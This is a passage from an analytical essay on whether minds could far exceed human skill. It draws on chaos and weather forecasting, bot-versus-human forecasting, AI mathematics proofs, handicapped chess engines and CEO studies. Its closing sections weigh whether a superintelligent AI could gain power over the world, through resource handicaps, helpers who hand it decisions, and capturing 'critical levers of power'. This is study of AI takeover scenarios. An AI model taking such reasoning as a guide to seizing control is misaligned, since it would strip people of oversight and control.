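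Being this general loses very little accuracy when a narrower assumption is true, and can gain a great deal when it is false. A forecaster's overall score is the product of the probabilities it gave to each result that occurred. Suppose a fair coin comes up heads exactly 500 times in 1,000 flips. The general rule's score is only about 25 times smaller than that of a forecaster who knew the coin was fair. If a biased coin comes up heads 730 times, the general rule's score is about 10⁴⁶ times larger than that of a forecaster who kept assuming a fair coin.

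People are more general still, because they would notice the repeated pattern in heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, while the rule would only yield an estimate that about a third of the flips are heads. Yudkowsky places Solomonoff induction above people. It is an ideal method that covers every pattern a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. This ordering shows that generality can come in degrees, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that humans are already at the top. But no computer can run Solomonoff induction, so the ordering doesn't by itself show that anyone could build something more general than a human.

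Deutsch would reject the ordering, because he thinks methods that only adjust the probabilities of existing ideas can't create new ones. Solomonoff induction avoids this objection by starting with every computable idea, but no possible machine could do that. A real mind has to come up with its own ideas, and nobody has a good measure of how general the human ability to do this is.

Yudkowsky answers Chollet by pointing out that people have walked on the Moon, although no human ancestor lived there. Human thinking still worked because the Moon has much in common with the Earth, including that past experience is a guide to the future. People also learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, and he expects they could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a control panel. His strongest reply is to ask why Chollet's reasoning doesn't rule out humans being far more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees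 also depend on their bodies and surroundings, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to them too, but a related species still learned to build rockets.

In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, Kaura answers Hoel with evidence about people. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, whereas Hoel describes mental abilities as sliders that mostly trade off against each other. Some savants have an extraordinary skill and no obvious difficulties elsewhere, which would be hard to explain if great skill at one task always required weakness at another. Savants usually do have severe difficulties, which seems to support Hoel, but Kaura suggests that these come from the way brains develop, since there are many more ways to damage a brain than to improve it.

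The positive correlation between abilities is compatible with trade-offs between them. People with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars, even though nobody can spend the same money on both, because some people have more money than others. Similarly, each brain might have to divide a limited capacity between its abilities, while some brains have more capacity to divide. If so, Hoel is right about trade-offs within a fixed capacity, but wrong to infer that no mind could be better than a human's at everything humans do. A machine with a hundred times the capacity could divide it in the same proportions as a person and do better at every task.

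Machines may also be able to escape trade-offs more easily. A person whose good memory interferes with creative thinking can't turn that memory off, but Kaura thinks an artificial mind could switch such abilities on and off to suit the problem. A computer can also load a chess program when it needs one and delete it afterwards. When a reader suggested something similar, Hoel replied that strapping a corkscrew to a sledgehammer doesn't make a good universal tool. But each tool strapped to a hammer adds weight to every swing, whereas a program that isn't running only takes up storage.

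Specialists have an advantage on tasks that people can define beforehand, and Pinker also told Walker that he sees no reason to want one system that does everything. Deutsch answered with the example of someone in 1900 who wanted to generate more electricity. Nobody then could have known that the properties of the uranium atom would matter, so a machine that could think only about steam engines and batteries would never have invented nuclear power. To solve problems of this sort, a mind must be general enough to look in places its designers did not think of.

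### What a trade-off would say about humans

If no-free-lunch reasoning were applied to minds across all possible problems, and not just those in the actual world, it would prove too much. Averaged over all possible problems, humans would do no better than ants, and ants would do no better than random guessing. Every mind would be as general as a mind can be, so having that generality would not set humans apart.

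Hoel's narrower principle, if sound, would show that there is no single best mind, but not that humans are among the best. One of his readers suggested that there might be many equally good minds with different strengths, all far above the human level, and the principle doesn't rule this out. Hoel himself accepts that superhuman ability is possible but thinks nearly unlimited ability is not.

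## How much room there is above human skill in particular tasks

The room above human skill is easier to estimate one task at a time, and researchers now have measurements for several tasks. Arguments about minds in general don't show how much better than a person anything could be at proving theorems or predicting the weather.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two ways a task can leave little room above human skill. It may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. Calling a fair coin toss is an extreme case, since no mind could do better than a child who is right half the time. Humans are therefore near-optimal at it, though this doesn't give them control over anything.

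### Chaos and the weather

Heninger and Johnson's main reason for expecting such low ceilings is chaos. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If an error doubles every T days, an initial error e₀ grows after t days to

e₀ × 2^(t/T).

If the error in a forecast starts at e₀ and doubles every T days, it takes T × log₂(E/e₀) days to reach E, the size at which the forecast becomes useless. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately therefore adds only T × log₂ 1,000 days, or about ten doubling times, which is about ten days if errors double every day.

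Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round disk on the table. Over 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by about four bounces, and quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurement.

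Small disturbances in the weather may also grow faster than large ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that errors take eight days to spread from large storms to the whole globe, four days to reach those storms from features half their size, two days to reach those features from ones half as large, and so on. The total is 8 + 4 + 2 + …, which never exceeds 16 days however small the first error was. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect. If it operates, better measurements can't extend forecasts beyond a fixed limit.

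The traditional estimate of how far ahead weather can be forecast is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Later work has changed the estimate only modestly. One study found that reducing today's errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of their size would extend skillful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In other studies, simulated atmospheres that began almost identical took about 17 days to diverge fully in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

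Present forecasts fall well short of that. Forecasters usually compare how far the predicted and actual weather each depart from the average for the time of year, and call a forecast useful if these departures have a correlation of at least 0.6. By this test, two AI weather models examined in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) are useful for about nine days. Useful forecasts could therefore extend most of a week further before reaching even the traditional limit.

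Vonich and Hakim think there may be much more room. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to forecast from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, worked out how changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and repeatedly adjusted that state. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in such starting data, and they cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. Every forecast improved. In 61 cases the researchers adjusted the starting state to fit 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill until day 33.

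Nobody can forecast this way, because the method requires knowing the weather in advance. The adjustments also partly corrected faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

Another problem is that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small and fast processes. They tested four versions of Pangu-Weather, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With one-hour steps, small errors grew much as they do in physics-based simulations, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. In a simplified mathematical atmosphere, a model trained only on the large, slow changes predicted them with about a seventh of the error of a model trained on every detail.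 GraphCast's month of skill might therefore be due more to what its training data omit than to how predictable the atmosphere is.

Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere for a month, which would be surprising if small disturbances always ruined large-scale predictions within two weeks. That is a fair point, but a fit found in hindsight is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because small adjustments to a chaotic model's starting state can push its later course towards almost any target.

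AI models have already passed an earlier supposed limit on weather forecasting. By one estimate, predicting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that today's AI models learn from about 40 years, yet outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures. The estimate was for a method that finds a past day closely resembling today and predicts the weather that followed it. Neural networks instead learn general rules for how weather changes, so a limit calculated for the older method need not apply to them.

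### Controlling what nobody can predict

Control may be possible even where prediction fails. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, which swings chaotically when left alone. Vibrating it fast enough holds it upright, and this doesn't require predicting how it would otherwise have moved.

A reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* similarly objects that its calculation describes a ball bouncing on a table with no player, so it can't show how well anyone could play. Heninger accepts that players improve by keeping the ball where it is more predictable, but he still thinks chaos limits how skilled they can become.

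How much chaos matters in pinball depends on how often the player can intervene. Predicting the ball's position to within a centimetre after 12 bounces would require atomic precision at the start. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need to know its position only to within two millimetres each time, because the error would grow fivefold before the next nudge corrected it. A real player can act only when the ball comes back to the flippers, so the best possible play lies somewhere between these cases.

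Steering has limits too. A small push can have large effects on a chaotic system, but choosing the right one requires knowing what it will do. A person who stops intervening soon loses control of the system. Opponents can also make themselves hard to predict, for example by rolling dice to choose their next move.

Often people don't need to steer either, because they can prepare for anything likely to happen. A farmer with a barn can keep hay dry without knowing which days it will rain. So even if nobody can predict the weather well, it may still be possible to cope with it well.

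*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos, which assumes that chaos is common and that planning requires prediction, also implies that humans can't plan much, yet they do. To conclude that nothing could plan much better than humans, one would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the regularities there are, and chaos theory can't show that.

### Forecasting elections and wars

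Some people think humans have found nearly all the useful regularities in world politics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections. They accept that machines far surpass people at chess, where speed matters, but argue that most of the remaining error in forecasting is "irreducible" because chance plays a large part in events.

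The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, shows what irreducible error means. If an event has a real chance p of happening and a forecaster puts it at q, the expected score is

2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)².

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.5. A perfect judge of the odds sets q equal to p, which removes the second term and leaves only the first, the irreducible error.

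But the probability p depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the news suggests a 70 per cent chance for each of 300 events. Nobody who relies on the news can expect to score better than 0.42. Now suppose someone reads further and finds that 200 of the events have a 95 per cent chance and the other 100 have a 20 per cent chance. The average is still 70 per cent, but the best expected score falls to 0.17, so more than half of the error that seemed irreducible came from not having read enough.

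AI systems have an advantage in the research that forecasting requires. De Neufville, a forecaster, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He works with Preseen, a company that makes such systems. For one question, Preseen's agent read official Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. The figures below, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, are the bots' average scores per question relative to the professionals, where zero means the two teams did equally well.

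| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in mid-2025 was too large to attribute to chance. *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of −28.63 to −11.41 for the gap that season. By summer 2026 the lead had shrunk so much that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 94 per cent of the time if the teams were equally good. That result implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the bots could be several points better or worse than the professionals.

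### Whether the tie marks a ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts a tie between people and machines if both have reached the limit. But bots that started far behind would also have to draw level with people before pulling far ahead. Two close seasons can't distinguish these possibilities, and Wilson found that the change from spring to summer was too small to be statistically significant.

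Older evidence seems to favour a ceiling on forecasting skill. A study of prediction markets, where people bet on future events, found that in 2010 they beat very simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sports and 6 per cent for films. If thousands of bettors can improve so little on a crude model, perhaps most of the remaining error is due to chance. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that these are percentages of root-mean-squared error, which are hard to interpret. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that forecasting has more room for improvement.

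A calculation supports his point that a small percentage reduction in error can bring a large practical advantage. Someone who knows nothing about a match and answers 50 per cent has a root-mean-squared error of 0.5. Someone who knows that home teams win 60 per cent of the time has an error of √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49, only 2 per cent lower, yet could make a good living from even-money bets on home teams.

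AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that Alexander is too ready to extrapolate the progress of forecasting bots. The newsletter also argues that a ceiling on forecasting would vindicate Narayanan and Kapoor less than he allows.

A tie would also be uninformative if the bots were copying people. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar near-tie in July 2026 between AI systems and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an earlier model's forecasts on that benchmark correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A bot that repeats the market price will do about as well as the people who set it, whether or not better forecasts are possible.

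Copying can't explain how a bot beats the market, though. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander describes meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Luck could account for some of the gain, since founders whose systems lost money had less reason to talk about it. If the gain came mostly from skill, the people setting those prices were far from the best possible performance.

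The most persuasive sign of room above human skill is an error that human and AI forecasters share. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in early summer both gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof in September. One such miss could easily be chance, but according to Alexander, top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Chance should produce errors in both directions. Because these errors all ran in the same direction, a forecaster who raised every estimate would have done better.

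De Neufville also points to faults in the bots that should be easy to fix, such as trouble reading some web pages. Human professionals can still do better than most bots. In Wilson's ranking of individuals, four professionals beat every bot, although people held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. AI systems took the first two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to both people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

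Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about AI has so far held against teams of professionals, but their explanation for it has less support. As in games, a better sign of a ceiling would be that extra effort stopped helping, for example if the bots kept tying with the professionals even as they gained computing power and better access to documents.

### Proving theorems

A much clearer answer came from mathematics in 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, by then at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof took up 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities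 certified it the next day, according to their statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so people working without AI were clearly not solving such problems nearly as fast as possible. The first proof was not the best possible either, since a version posted five days later needed only 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

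A single famous problem might be a special case, so in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. The rate rose from less than one a year to the equivalent of 64 a year, an increase of at least about seventyfold.

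Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the view that AI is just good at searching for counterexamples, which can settle a conjecture without much insight.

A problem's fame is an imperfect guide to its difficulty, and people chose many of the problems and directed some of the work. Still, a rise this large is hard to explain if human mathematicians were already near-optimal. Mathematics also has no equivalent of the butterfly effect, because a valid step stays valid however many steps follow it. There was evidently plenty of room above human performance, even though some statements can't be proved from the usual axioms.

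### Diagnosing illness

Medicine involves more uncertainty than mathematics, since two illnesses can produce the same symptoms and tests can be wrong. In a study published in *Science* and described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI measured how much of doctors' error is avoidable. Its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests, as a doctor does with a new patient.

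| Cases | AI system correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians got 64 per cent of the hard cases wrong, and the AI got 17 per cent wrong. The physicians had reference materials for these cases, so looking up facts was not enough to close the gap. The AI had the same opportunities to ask questions and order tests, so at least 47 percentage points of the physicians' error was avoidable. The remaining 17 points may include mistakes that a better system would avoid, as well as cases that nobody could have solved from the information available.

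The hard cases favour an AI with knowledge of every specialty. A generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist, and a hospital might bring several together. The study doesn't measure how much room for improvement there is over a team like that. But the AI also had a large lead, 33 points, on the emergency cases, which are closer to a generalist's ordinary work. The gap could be different in a real clinic, because simulated patients can't be examined by touch or become too frightened to answer.

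### What differences between people reveal

When there is no machine for comparison, one might try to estimate the room above human skill from how much people differ. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* finds wide differences on many tasks. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive.

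Like the example of von Neumann, such differences show that it is possible to outperform the average person, but not how far it is possible to outperform the best people. For example, the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, but nobody could work out the speed of a motorcycle from that ratio.

AI Impacts also explains why people would differ in ability no matter how high the upper limit was. Every generation has new harmful mutations, and natural selection takes time to remove them. Some differences in ability may therefore come from faults in a shared design. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better. If faults explain most of the variation, a person without faults would show the limit of the human design, and a different design might still do much better.

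Small differences in skill between people are just as ambiguous. Nearly all adults draw at noughts and crosses because they play it perfectly. But in some professions, experienced people do little better than beginners, and both do badly. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Sotala reproduces a list of professions from a 1992 review of expertise, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while parole officers, stock brokers and intelligence analysts perform badly.

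There are two possible explanations for the bad performance. One is that some things have no stable patterns to learn, which would leave little room to improve on human skill. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue this, and give the example that if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have changed in ways nobody could foresee. The other explanation is that people seldom find out whether they were right. An intelligence analyst, for example, may face a new kind of problem every week and rarely learn how the last one turned out. There may then be plenty of patterns to learn, and a lot of room to improve for anyone who gets better feedback.

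Feedback is evidently part of the explanation for intelligence analysts. In a tournament that scored every forecast, superforecasters without secret information outperformed professional analysts who had it. Sotala reports in an earlier draft that the superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. Kahneman and Klein were writing about longer-term forecasts and could still be right about them.

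How predictable an event is also depends on the forecaster's abilities. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, whereas computer models can follow thousands of variables. Some events that look random may therefore have patterns too complicated for anyone to hold in mind. Sotala concludes that prediction has real limits, but that their existence is no reason to think humans are close to them.

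### Which tasks have little headroom

The results allow a rough sorting of tasks by how far the best unaided people are from the ceiling.

| Task | Headroom | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses, checkers | Small | The best people play almost perfectly |
| Predicting a pinball's position after 12 bounces | Small | Atomic-scale uncertainty grows too large |
| Proving theorems | Large | Many famous problems fell within months |
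| Diagnosing hard cases as a lone generalist | Large | An AI avoided most of the errors |
| Forecasting the weather 10 to 15 days ahead | Large | Better starting data should extend useful skill |
| Forecasting the weather a month ahead | Unknown | Skill has appeared only in hindsight |
| Forecasting world events | Unknown | Machines have caught up but may not have stopped |
| Persuading people to act against their interests | Unknown | Existing tests ask people to give up very little |

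The weather row is an exception to "unaided", because nobody forecasts ten days ahead without a computer. The difference between aided and unaided people matters for the other rows too. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who are using AI, and even if the two tied permanently, that would not show that unaided people are near the best possible performance.

Persuasion is the hardest of these tasks to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. They point out that people in existing tests only had to say whether they believed something, or at most give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do without much persuading. To run a test with more at stake, researchers would have to talk people into seriously harming themselves, and no ethics committee would approve that.

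## Whether better thinking would bring more control over the world

Machines now outperform people at proving theorems and diagnosing difficult cases, but near-optimality at controlling the world is a different matter, because good thinking does not always bring control. An engineer washed up alone on an island would know far more than the island's first settlers did, and might still go hungrier than they did. Given years, the engineer could make tools and then use them to make better ones. "Room above humans" can therefore refer to three different ceilings:

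- **thinking:** how well any mind could predict and plan
- **power with present resources:** how much control the best possible planner would have using only the people, machines, energy and data that exist now
- **power with enlarged resources:** how much control a planner could have after using its thinking to get more of these

Most sceptics about superintelligence argue that better thinking would add little power with present resources. Even if they are right, humans could still be far below the other two ceilings.

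### Experiments that take time

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because much of the necessary data isn't in it. Experiments on living things can take years, and a cell's metabolism can't be hurried. He says physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, so people still have to check them against reality.

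Simple arithmetic supports him. If a ten-year research project consists of four years of thinking and six years of waiting for experiments, someone who thinks a thousand times as fast would still need just over six years to finish it.

But better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose one of 1,024 compounds cures a disease, and each test takes a week but can cover a mixture of many compounds. Testing them one at a time would take about ten years on average. Testing half of the remaining compounds each week would take ten weeks, even though each test still takes a week. With 1,024 laboratories, each could test one compound and the search would take only a week, so extra resources can sometimes replace better thinking.

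In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) uses a mathematical model of an agent that learns by Bayes' theorem, and concludes that there are important limits to how far such an agent can improve its predictions by modifying itself. One reason to expect this is that an agent that already uses the available data perfectly can do better only by collecting more.

People don't use their data perfectly, though. Astronomers knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 without a new instrument. Kelly himself expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, and denies only that the results would be instant. A better thinker could still gain a lot of power over years or decades.

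### How much skill a chess queen is worth

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, from his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel argues that resources can matter more than intelligence. He imagines a machine 100 times smarter than a human at every kind of problem people work on. He says he could beat it at chess if it had only a king and pawns. He thinks great human players with a 30-second head start could probably beat it consistently at StarCraft, a computer game about gathering materials and building armies. In his view, intelligence often matters less as games become more complex, because predictions get worse and sheer numbers count for more. He says no strategy could consistently win a game called Conquer the World, in which one agent starts alone against every nation.

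Hoel gives no measurements, but chess players have tested how much material makes up for a given lead in skill. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played Stockfish 14 with some of its pieces missing. Titotal's rating was about 1100 and the program's about 3550, which by the Elo formula gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. Titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, about half when it lacked two bishops, and about 2 per cent when it lacked a rook.

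Titotal won by exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points and a set without the queen is worth 30. If the players exchange all their bishops and knights, each loses 12 points, leaving 27 against 18. This increases the lead of the side with the queen from 30 to 50 per cent, and the program has fewer pieces to set traps with.

Stockfish was a poor test of how far skill can make up for a disadvantage, because its developers did not train it to play weaker opponents from a worse starting position. Other programmers have adapted another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, to do this. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a person now needs nearly the strength of an international master to break even in fast games against the version that starts without a queen. The results below also come from Leela Chess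 Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) and a forum post by lkaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025).

| Human players | Leela's handicap | Result for the humans |
|---|---|---|
| Club players and masters, average rating 2166, slow games | Rook | 5 wins, 8 draws, 18 losses |
| Hikaru Nakamura, fast games | Rook | Lost 9.5 to 4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, fast games | Knight | Lost 14 to 2 |
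| Jeffery Xiong, fast games | Queen, in return for a knight | Won 20 to 14 |

After masters and grandmasters had played hundreds of games in the queen-for-knight challenge, only Xiong, one of the world's best players at fast chess, had come out ahead. People do better with more time to think. According to Leela Chess Zero's estimates, an extra rook is enough for an international master to break even against the program in slow games, but in fast games the program usually beats even elite grandmasters who have one.

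An advantage in resources also helps people more if they know how to use it. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player of roughly international master strength, but only about 50 to an average eight-year-old.

Hoel is right that no amount of skill can save some positions. But guesses about how large a disadvantage skill can overcome are hard to trust, because the answer in chess changed so much once programmers trained engines for the task. Chess also leaves out much of what clever people do when outnumbered, such as inventing things and persuading opponents to change sides. Titotal thinks secrets, inventions and betrayals would favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict, but also that the imbalance in resources could be far larger than a queen.

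Conquer the World is hard mainly because the agent starts alone. One of Hoel's readers suggests that people might willingly hand over decisions to an AI, much as they have come to depend on electricity. An agent with millions of willing helpers would not have that disadvantage.

### Whether leaders are unusually clever

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that extra processing power helps less as plans get longer, because events become so hard to predict that simple rules of thumb do as well as anything else. Other people can check an engineer's bridge design before anyone builds it, but a company's strategy may take years to prove right or wrong. Barak and Edelman also argue that the leaders of large organizations are not exceptionally clever. If processing power were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent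 on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above average.

In the cited scores from the Swedish army's tests of conscripts, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees were about 0.85 standard deviations above average and members of parliament about 0.7, compared with 1.2 for doctors.

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018), a larger study of the same tests, followed 1.3 million men who took them at about 18, including some 26,000 who later ran companies. Army psychologists also interviewed each man and rated qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. These ratings are the study's measure of noncognitive ability. The figures below are for companies with assets above 10 billion kronor, or about $1.3 billion.

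| Measure | Share of men ranking below the median large-company chief executive |
|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% |
| Height | 74% |
| All three combined | 95% |
| Pay | 99.9% |

Barak and Edelman are therefore right that these leaders are clever but not exceptional. Fewer than one in five were in the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability. America's largest companies may be more selective. Adams and colleagues mention an estimate that 39 per cent of Fortune 500 chief executives attended universities with entry scores that probably put these executives in the top 1 per cent, though going to such a university also brings useful connections.

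In the Swedish study, the logarithm of executives' pay rose almost in a straight line with cognitive ability, even when the highest scorers were divided into groups of about 1 per cent of the population each. The scores therefore don't show that extra intelligence stops being useful, since pay should then level off above some score. But pay is an imperfect measure of how well someone runs a company. Companies whose executives had higher cognitive scores had slightly worse operating performance, perhaps because struggling companies look harder for clever people. Cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height together explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in chief executives' pay.

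Companies also look for several qualities in a chief executive, so they will often pass over the cleverest candidate. The study found that noncognitive ability had a relative weight of 58 per cent in predicting who became a chief executive, compared with 31 per cent for cognitive ability and 12 per cent for height. If companies used exactly these weights, the three traits were unrelated, and only the top 0.1 per cent on the combined score got the job, the people chosen would average only about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, instead of three or more. The figure would be higher if clever people also tended to have the other traits, so this explains only part of the gap.

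Luck and experience probably explain much of the rest. For every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 men in lower management had a combination of traits at least as good as the median chief executive's. Adams and colleagues doubt that so many were uninterested in the top job, and suggest that work experience, connections and luck may explain who got it.

Barak and Edelman answer that companies pay chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if it helped. That assumes a board can tell which candidate will plan best for the next decade. If it can't, boards may appoint people who are only ordinary at long-range planning, even if that skill is very valuable. The scores also cover only humans. If people differ little in how far ahead they can plan, connections and luck will determine who rises, even if a much better planner could achieve far more.

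### When a simple player beats a clever one

In some conflicts, the party with fewer options does better. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to explain why animals competing for food or mates often avoid serious fights. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals want the same prize. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove shares the prize with another Dove but retreats from a Hawk.

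Suppose winning the prize adds 4 to a player's payoff and an injury subtracts 10. If two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so each averages ½ × 4 − ½ × 10 = −3. The table shows the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Play Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Play Dove | 0 | 2 |

Neither strategy is always better. In a large population, both average 1.2 when 40 per cent of the animals are Hawks, so the two kinds can coexist.

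If one player is too simple to do anything except play Hawk, and a clever, flexible opponent knows this, the opponent's best reply is Dove, which scores 0 instead of −3. The simple player then gets the whole prize. A reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* concludes from games like this that "stupid can beat smart". The game is also called Chicken, after a contest between two drivers heading straight for each other. A driver who visibly can't turn forces a sensible opponent to swerve. During the Cold War, some people argued for automatic nuclear retaliation on similar grounds, since a threat is more believable if nobody can reconsider it.

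The simple player wins because its commitment is obvious, but a clever player can commit itself too, for example by locking its steering wheel first. It may also be able to change the payoffs. Suppose it invents armour that reduces the harm from its own injuries from 10 to 2. Its average payoff from fighting a Hawk is now ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1, which is better than retreating. So it will fight, and the committed player will average −3 instead of 4.

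People deal with fire ants in much the same way. They can't frighten off a colony that attacks whatever disturbs its mound, but they can leave poisoned bait nearby and walk away. Inflexibility helps most when the other side has no easier or safer way to fight, and better thinking helps find such ways.

### How thinking adds to resources

People obtained most of their resources by thinking, though much of the sceptics' case treats resources as fixed. An army or a steelworks exists because people worked out how to build and organize it. Governments can also run short of resources through poor planning, as happened with sterile screwworm flies.

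In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding objects to giving thought so much of the credit. He argues that new machines come from a large system of tools, of which human ingenuity is only one component. Designers already rely on computer programs for calculations that no person could do. A reader of Astral Codex Ten similarly points out that people kill tigers with the help of fire, a forge and iron, and infers that microscopic self-copying machines would struggle to outdo bacteria because they would have to work without such outside help.

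Vinding is right that a mind needs materials and equipment. But people designed today's tools using worse ones, so needing tools mainly limits how fast power can grow and is weak evidence about how much power a better thinker could eventually have.

That eventual limit is also hard to judge from the technology of a single period. A European lord in 1200 could have estimated fairly well how many men it would take to storm his castle, given the height of its walls and the number of his archers. He could not have allowed for cannon, which were knocking down such walls by the fifteenth century. An estimate of what a better thinker could do may be wrong for the same reason if it considers only the methods known today. The example doesn't prove that anything as important as gunpowder remains to be discovered. It also doesn't support the idea that one brilliant mind could develop such a technology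 quickly, since guns took many people centuries of experiments.

New techniques can make up for a large disadvantage in numbers. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for the risks of AI, gives the example of Portugal in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. This small, fairly poor kingdom had somewhat better ships, cannon and navigation than its rivals in the Indian Ocean and elsewhere. Its captains defeated larger fleets, controlled important sea routes and forced much bigger states to grant them trading rights. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* infers that a cleverer party needs to capture only "a few critical levers of power". But the Portuguese were not cleverer than the people they fought, so their success is evidence of what better techniques can do, whoever thinks of them. It was greatest at sea and along coasts, where their ships and cannon were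 most useful.

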